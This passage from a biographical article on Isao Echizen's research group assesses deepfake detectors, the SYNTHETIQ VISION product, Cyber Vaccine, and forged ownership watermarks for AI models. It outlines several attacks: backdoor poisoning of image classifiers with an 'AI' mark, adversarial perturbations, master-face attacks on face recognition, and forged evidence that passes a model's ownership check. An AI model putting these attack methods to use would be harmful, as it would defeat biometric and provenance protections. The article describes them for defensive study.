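On forgery methods absent from the training data, accuracy fell to 52.3% for Deepfakes and 54.1% for FaceSwap, barely better than chance. The group pointed out that the masks were still right for 84.7% of pixels on FaceSwap. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a blank mask would score 85% if half of the pictures were real and the forger altered 30% of each fake.

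The group retrained the network on ten frames from each of 100 real and 100 FaceSwap videos, using 40 more videos of each kind to choose the best version. Accuracy on FaceSwap rose sharply to 83.7%, slightly above the 82.0% of the network without masks. A defender who obtains a few examples of a new forgery method can therefore adapt a detector quickly, but has to know that the method exists.

### Claims to be first

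The IEICE award citation *Pioneering research and social implementation to prevent the spread of fake media* calls MesoNet the world's first method for detecting fake facial videos using AI. It also credits the three detectors with creating the field of deepfake detection. The National Institute of Informatics made much the same claims in April 2025, when it announced a national prize for Echizen, Yamagishi and Babaguchi.

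The dates do not support the claim to be first. In 2017 Zhou and colleagues presented a neural network for detecting tampered faces in still pictures. In March 2018 Rössler and colleagues released FaceForensics, which contains more than a thousand videos and Face2Face forgeries of them, and reported results for detectors including Xception, which classified 98.1% of lightly compressed frames correctly. MesoInception-4 later achieved 93.4%. Afchar and colleagues acknowledged that the published Xception result was better than theirs, but could not reproduce it.

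Li, Chang and Lyu's *In Ictu Oculi* appeared in June 2018, three months before the MesoNet preprint. It describes a neural network that checks whether the person in a video blinks, because people in early deepfakes rarely blinked convincingly. The tests included videos made with the Deepfake tool. Both teams presented their detectors at the same IEEE workshop that December.

Afchar and colleagues claimed less, writing that they knew of no other method dedicated to the Deepfake technique. That claim is easier to defend because the blinking detector looks for missing blinks rather than traces of one tool, though it had already been tried on that tool's output. MesoNet was among the first few detectors of its kind, and its public code helped others build on it. IEICE counts more than 1,600 citations. But several groups entered the field within a year, so it had no single founder. Echizen's group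 has a better claim to foresight, because the media clone project started before deepfakes existed.

The citation also describes Capsule-Forensics as robust against unseen fakes. In both capsule papers, the group tested the network on the kinds of forgery it had trained on, so those results cannot show that it is robust against unseen kinds.

### Performance on newer fakes

There seem to be no published scores for these three detectors on faces faked in 2025 or 2026. Researchers still use MesoNet for comparison, and *A Large-scale Universal Evaluation Benchmark For Face Forgery Detection* (2024) included it among 13 detectors. The multi-task network scored near chance on methods of its own time, which suggests that a detector with its original 2018 or 2019 training would do badly now. Current generators can create an entire face from a written description, so a fake may have no pasted area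 or blurred face against a sharp background for a detector to find.

Evidence from voice detection is similar. Yamagishi showed that a detector using conventional sound features and trained on a 2019 collection of fakes had an EER of about 3% on clean recordings from that collection, but that its EER reached 31% on compressed recordings from newer voice-conversion systems. Detectors built on large models pretrained on huge amounts of natural speech had EERs of no more than about 11%. Even so, Yamagishi concluded that every detector eventually needs new data and retraining. By 2024 Nguyen, Yamagishi and Echizen were also studying large pretrained models for detecting fake faces. By then, the early detectors had contributed to SYNTHETIQ VISION, the program that NII licenses to companies.

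### Posts and awards

Echizen is the last-named author of all three papers, usually the place of the head of a laboratory, and held senior management posts while the group wrote them. According to the CV in the National Institute of Informatics' *Isao Echizen*, Echizen was adviser to NII's director general for a year from April 2017, then deputy director general for two years, until March 2020, and also acting director general in the second of those two years. In April 2019 Echizen also became a professor in the University of Tokyo's Department of Information and Communication Engineering, while remaining a professor at NII.

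The same CV lists two five-year impact awards from the IEEE's biometrics conference, in September 2023 and September 2024. The 2023 award went to the multi-task paper, as the National Institute of Informatics' *A paper by Project Asst. Prof. NGUYEN HONG HUY, former Project Researcher* (2023) confirms. The CV does not name the 2024 winner, and Nguyen's own CV lists only the 2023 award. MesoNet and Capsule-Forensics are unlikely to have won the 2024 award, because the group presented both at other conferences.

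## Research centre, licensed detector and government advice, 2020–2026

In December 2020 Echizen began leading FakeMedia, a project broader in scope than the work on media clones. It ran until March 2026 under CREST, a team research grant programme of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). The principal co-investigators were Babaguchi and Kazutoshi Sasahara of the Tokyo Institute of Technology. The project's stated target was the "infodemic", a flood of unreliable information that causes fear or confusion, such as the unfounded claims about cures that circulated during the COVID-19 pandemic.

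### Three kinds of fake media

In slides for a government panel, Echizen divides fake media (media made or altered to deceive people or mislead AI) into three kinds. Media clones, the subject of the 2016 project, include deepfakes. Propaganda media are deliberately edited to sway public opinion. Adversarial examples are inputs that make an AI system malfunction or give a wrong answer, often through changes too small for people to notice.

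The slides also mention pandemic photographs taken with a telephoto lens, which makes people look closer together than they are. These photographs were not AI-generated and the effect requires no editing, so a perfect deepfake detector would pass them as real.

The project therefore aimed to build detectors that would show what kind of fake they had found, in a form people could understand, as well as whether an item was real or fake. It also aimed to neutralise fake media so that people could still view it, and AI could still learn from it, without being misled. Its last aim was to help people make decisions through social systems that make information more reliable. By November 2024 the project had produced 46 journal papers and 110 peer-reviewed conference papers.

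*Imitation Game for Adversarial Disillusion with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Generative AI* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence against two types of attack on software that recognises objects. In one, the attacker makes a small change to a picture so that the software misclassifies it. Most tests of this attack limited the change to 8 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. In the other, the attacker slips wrongly labelled pictures bearing a mark into the training data, and the trained software then gives the wrong label whenever the mark appears. For the mark, the group put a small white square with the letters "AI" on 10% of the training pictures.

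The usual defences compress or filter a picture. Light filtering leaves some of the disturbance behind, while strong filtering destroys details needed for classification. The group instead told ChatGPT, working with the image generator DALL·E, to study the picture as if it had never encountered the object and then produce a new photorealistic picture of the object. The software then classified the new picture.

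The method consistently neutralised both types of attack, according to Chang and colleagues. But they tested it on only 100 pictures, from ten classes such as churches and golf balls, and chose only pictures that the software classified correctly before any attack. The method redraws each picture and may turn one church into a different one, so it would not suit a news photograph or a face login.

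Echizen's group also devised attacks on biometric systems. One used a "master face", an artificial face that resembles many people's faces closely enough for a face recognition system to accept it as any of them. The group made master faces by repeatedly adjusting the numbers from which a generator produces a face, moving towards a region where the faces of registered users cluster. In a later study, the group did the same for finger veins, which some cash machines use to identify customers. The vein attack fooled an older system with hand-designed features, but systems using neural networks resisted it better. Nobody had reported a real master face attack by September 2023, and a fake-face detector can catch a master face.

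### The centre and SYNTHETIQ VISION

NII opened its Global Research Center for Synthetic Media in July 2021, with Echizen as director and Yamagishi as deputy. The centre brought FakeMedia together with VoicePersonae, a Japanese-French project on cloning and protecting voices that Yamagishi had led since 2018. According to JST's *First Practical Application of Deep Fake Video Detection Technology in Japan* (2025), the voice researchers split into competing teams of attackers and defenders. The centre works on generating synthetic media as well as detecting fakes. Its members include Babaguchi and Sasahara.

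Two months after opening, the centre announced SYNTHETIQ VISION, a program that detects fake faces in video. A company uploads a video to a server, and the program returns a score and a copy of the video with green frames around faces it classifies as real and red frames around those it classifies as AI-generated. Companies can also call the program from their own software through a web interface. NII's *AIが生成したフェイク顔映像を自動判定するプログラム「SYNTHETIQ VISION」をタレントの Deepfake映像検知に採用* (2023) cites MesoNet, Capsule-Forensics and the multi-task network as the research behind it.

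Those detectors were of little use to a company without deep learning specialists. Echizen said in an interview in NII Today's *The Challenge to Generative AI* (2023) that the team had therefore built every part a business would need, from user registration to the display of results. Echizen thought nobody would use the core technology otherwise. The team also applied for a patent, which the patent office registered in April 2023.

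The advertising and internet company CyberAgent took a paid licence for the program in 2022, which NII announced in January 2023. CyberAgent makes official 3D computer models of celebrities and hires them out for advertisements and events. It wanted to use the program to detect deepfakes of those celebrities. NII said, based on its own survey, that this was the first use of such a detector in a commercial service in Japan.

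Most enquiries, however, came from companies that check customers' identities online, for example when someone opens a bank account by showing their face to a phone camera. A second company licensed the program for this purpose in 2022, and several more have licensed it since. In his slides, Echizen suggests other uses, including checking footage before a news broadcast and evidence for the police.

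Neither NII nor JST gives an error rate for SYNTHETIQ VISION, and there seem to be no published independent tests of it. JST says only that it has "a certain degree of reliability" on compressed or low-resolution video. The equal error rates in Echizen's 2023 slides are for the early research detectors. The same slides report that SYNTHETIQ VISION correctly classified the March 2022 deepfake in which Ukraine's president appeared to call for surrender to Russia, but one correct result on a famous fake is almost no evidence of how often the program fails.

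The missing figure matters for identity checks because a fraudster may be able to try again. If a detector misses 10% of fakes, a fraudster who makes ten attempts with unrelated fakes has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of getting at least one through. A bank would need to know the program's error rate on current face-swapping tools, and then limit the number of attempts.

Using the detector's results as evidence raises a different difficulty, because a court would learn which parts of a face most affected the score but not what was wrong with them. The team can show these parts, such as the areas around the eyes and mouth, but Yamagishi told NII Today that they vary from picture to picture and do not necessarily look odd to a person.

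Echizen also argued that Japan should have its own detector, because a foreign supplier could withdraw its service or remove functions at any time. This is a fair argument for keeping the skills in Japan, but to decide whether this detector is better than a foreign one, a customer would need to compare the two on the same videos.

### Cyber Vaccine

Echizen's group also developed Cyber Vaccine, a method designed to recover the original face after a forger has replaced it, which a detector cannot do. Before the owner publishes a picture, the method hides information about the face in the hair, clothes and background around it. This approach resembles the watermarks of Echizen's Hitachi years.

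Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Vaccine for Deepfake Immunity*, describe how to apply the vaccine to a picture. Software crops the picture to a portrait, typically 64 by 64 pixels, and marks the outline of the face. A neural network called the vaccinator then alters the portrait slightly. The software puts the original face back, so only the area around it is changed, and the owner publishes the result.

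If a forger swaps the face, the rest of the picture stays intact. A second network, the neutraliser, receives the picture with the face blanked out and reconstructs the original face from the information hidden around it. The software then pastes this face into the picture.

The group trained the two networks together without deepfake software. A face swap makes the face untrustworthy but usually leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, so the group simulated every such attack by blanking out the whole face. If the neutraliser can restore a face from its surroundings alone, the forger's choice of tool should not matter. This avoids the main weakness of the early detectors, which failed on forgery methods absent from their training data. During training, the group also randomly shifted the outline and changed the colours to prepare the networks for imprecise face detection and ordinary image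 processing.

Training minimised the sum of three errors:

*L* = *L*ᵢₘₚ + *L*ᵣₑᵥ + *L*ᵥₐₗ

The first term measures how much the vaccinated picture differs from the original, and the second measures how much the restored face differs from the original. The third trains the neutraliser to leave the face blank if the picture was never vaccinated. Without this term, the neutraliser would generate a plausible face for any picture, and a user could mistake that face for the original.

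The group tested the method on 200 samples from FaceForensics++ videos. It compared restored and original faces using FaceNet, a network that turns a face into a list of numbers. The average similarity was 0.99, where 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. A network that had to guess the face from unvaccinated surroundings scored 0.57. Its faces looked plausible but differed visibly from the real ones. The gap shows that the restored face comes largely from the hidden information.

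Picture quality was also good, with an average peak signal-to-noise ratio above 40 decibels for the vaccinated videos and above 35 for the restored ones. These figures correspond to typical errors of less than about 2.6 and 4.5 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Chang and colleagues also reported success against the original Deepfake method, the newer face-swapping program SimSwap, and X2Face, which animates a person's face with someone else's movements. Moderate changes in blur, contrast and hue did little harm to the restored videos, and changes in brightness did somewhat more.

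The method can protect only pictures vaccinated before publication, so it cannot help the billions already online. A portrait of 64 by 64 pixels is also tiny compared with current video, and a larger face contains more detail to hide. A forger can avoid the vaccine by cropping tightly around the face, replacing the background or generating an entirely new video of the victim.

The published procedure also uses no secret key. A forger who obtained the vaccinator could presumably vaccinate a picture that already contained a false face, and the neutraliser would then "restore" the false face. The system could provide evidence of what a person really looked like only if there were a way to establish who had vaccinated the picture. Digital signatures, which Hitachi's group had embedded in watermarks in the 1990s, could be used for this.

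The group now also uses the word "vaccine" for a different protection, which adds patterns taken from fashion images to the clothes in a photograph so that person-detection software fails to find anybody. It is meant to stop outsiders from automatically collecting pictures of people, and Echizen described it to NII Today as a virtual version of the Privacy Visor. In the group's tests, it survived JPEG compression better than earlier methods. Like the visor, it works only until software makers fix the weakness it exploits. Echizen's SOKENDAI profile lists a further grant for Cyber Vaccine research from 2024 to 2026.

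### Advice on false information

From November 2023 to September 2024, Echizen sat on a Japanese communications ministry panel on how to keep online information sound. In a presentation to the panel on 27 November 2023, he argued that automated moderation, meaning software that detects fakes or checks facts, could become essential because people alone cannot do the work fast enough.

Echizen said that platforms should be open about how their moderation works and answer for its mistakes, but that nobody can easily explain why a neural network reached a particular result. He also warned that if a platform publishes its training data or benchmarks, forgers can use them to develop fakes that escape detection. New ways of generating false content keep appearing, so developers have to update their data and retrain their detectors regularly. Doing this without losing accuracy on older fakes is expensive,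 and Echizen questioned whether any detector could reliably handle so many methods.

The worry about publishing data is in tension with FakeMedia's policy of releasing its programs and datasets. The two are compatible if researchers share data for comparing methods while a platform keeps the details of its working detector private. But outsiders then cannot check the platform's claims, which is already a problem with SYNTHETIQ VISION.

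Echizen also told the panel that many research datasets and benchmarks do not reflect real conditions. He proposed that companies and universities develop and test detectors together, and that platforms and AI companies give researchers data. The slides also raise the question of who should choose and update the "reliable sources" in the databases that automated fact-checking software compares statements with.

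Because detection is hard to maintain, Echizen saw promise in watermarks that identify content as AI-made and cannot be separated from it. A year later, in slides for a talk at a quality management symposium, he repeated almost all of this advice but added that watermarks also have various problems.

The slide does not name the problems, but two were already familiar from the Hitachi years. An attacker may be able to damage a mark, and a forger has no reason to add one. A labelling rule would therefore help most with content from companies that follow it, and detectors would still be needed to identify the work of determined forgers.

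### Forged ownership of AI models

Someone can also fake a watermark. Echizen co-wrote a 2025 conference paper on this problem for watermarks that protect AI models themselves, which help prove who owns a model if others copy it. Typically, the owner trains the model to give a preset answer to marked inputs. If a suspect model gives the same answers, it is probably a copy, and the owner can check this without seeing the model's code. But an impostor can craft adversarial inputs that produce those answers, and then claim to own the model.

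*Agentic Copyright Watermarking against Adversarial Evidence Forgery with Purification-Agnostic Curriculum Proxy Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that forged inputs passed the ownership check almost 100% of the time on undefended models. The defence, which removes adversarial noise from each input before the model receives it, cut their success rate to 12% or 7%, depending on how the test limited the size of the noise.

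Cleaning also damages genuine marks, and only 59% of them still passed. The group therefore trained the model to tolerate cleaned inputs, which raised that share to 83%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs after cleaning rose from 87% to 90%, compared with 94% without cleaning.

These rates differ enough to settle a dispute if the judge tries several inputs. Suppose a claimant submits 20 and must succeed with at least 11. If the inputs succeed or fail independently, the true owner would lose less than once in a thousand disputes, and a forger with a success rate of 12% would win about four times in a million. The calculation is optimistic, because a forger who knows how the cleaning step works would look for a trick to defeat it, and one such trick could make many forged inputs succeed together.

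### Current projects, honours and posts

In December 2024, before FakeMedia ended, Echizen began leading a larger successor, SYNTHETIQ X, which is due to run until the financial year 2029. JST funds it through the K Program, which supports technologies that the government considers important to economic security. The project is meant to provide a research platform for preventing the spread of false information and defending against it. Echizen's CV also lists a role since October 2025 as a principal co-investigator on Social AI, a CREST project on designing AI around trust in an uncertain society.

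NII is also working with Fujitsu and other organisations on a platform against disinformation, a project they announced in October 2024. JST expects NII to play a key role in it. Such cooperation could supply the realistic test data that Echizen asked for in the advice to the ministry, if the partners are willing to share it.

The Information Processing Society of Japan made Echizen a fellow in June 2024. In April 2025, Echizen, Yamagishi and Babaguchi shared a national prize, the science minister's commendation. In a comment published by the National Institute of Informatics, Echizen promised to keep contributing to AI security. The three also received the IEICE Achievement Award that June.

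In April 2026, Echizen received the Ichimura Prize in Science with no co-recipient. NII's *Professor Isao Echizen receives the 58th Ichimura Prize in Science* links the award to the privacy and security risks that arose as smartphones spread and media processing improved. Echizen took it as recognition of all the research since the move from Hitachi in 2007, and thanked the students, staff and collaborators who had worked on it.

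In May 2026 Echizen's CV listed the posts of director of the synthetic media centre, professor at NII and director of NII's Information and Society Research Division. Echizen was also a professor at the University of Tokyo and SOKENDAI, and represented Japan in the International Federation for Information Processing.
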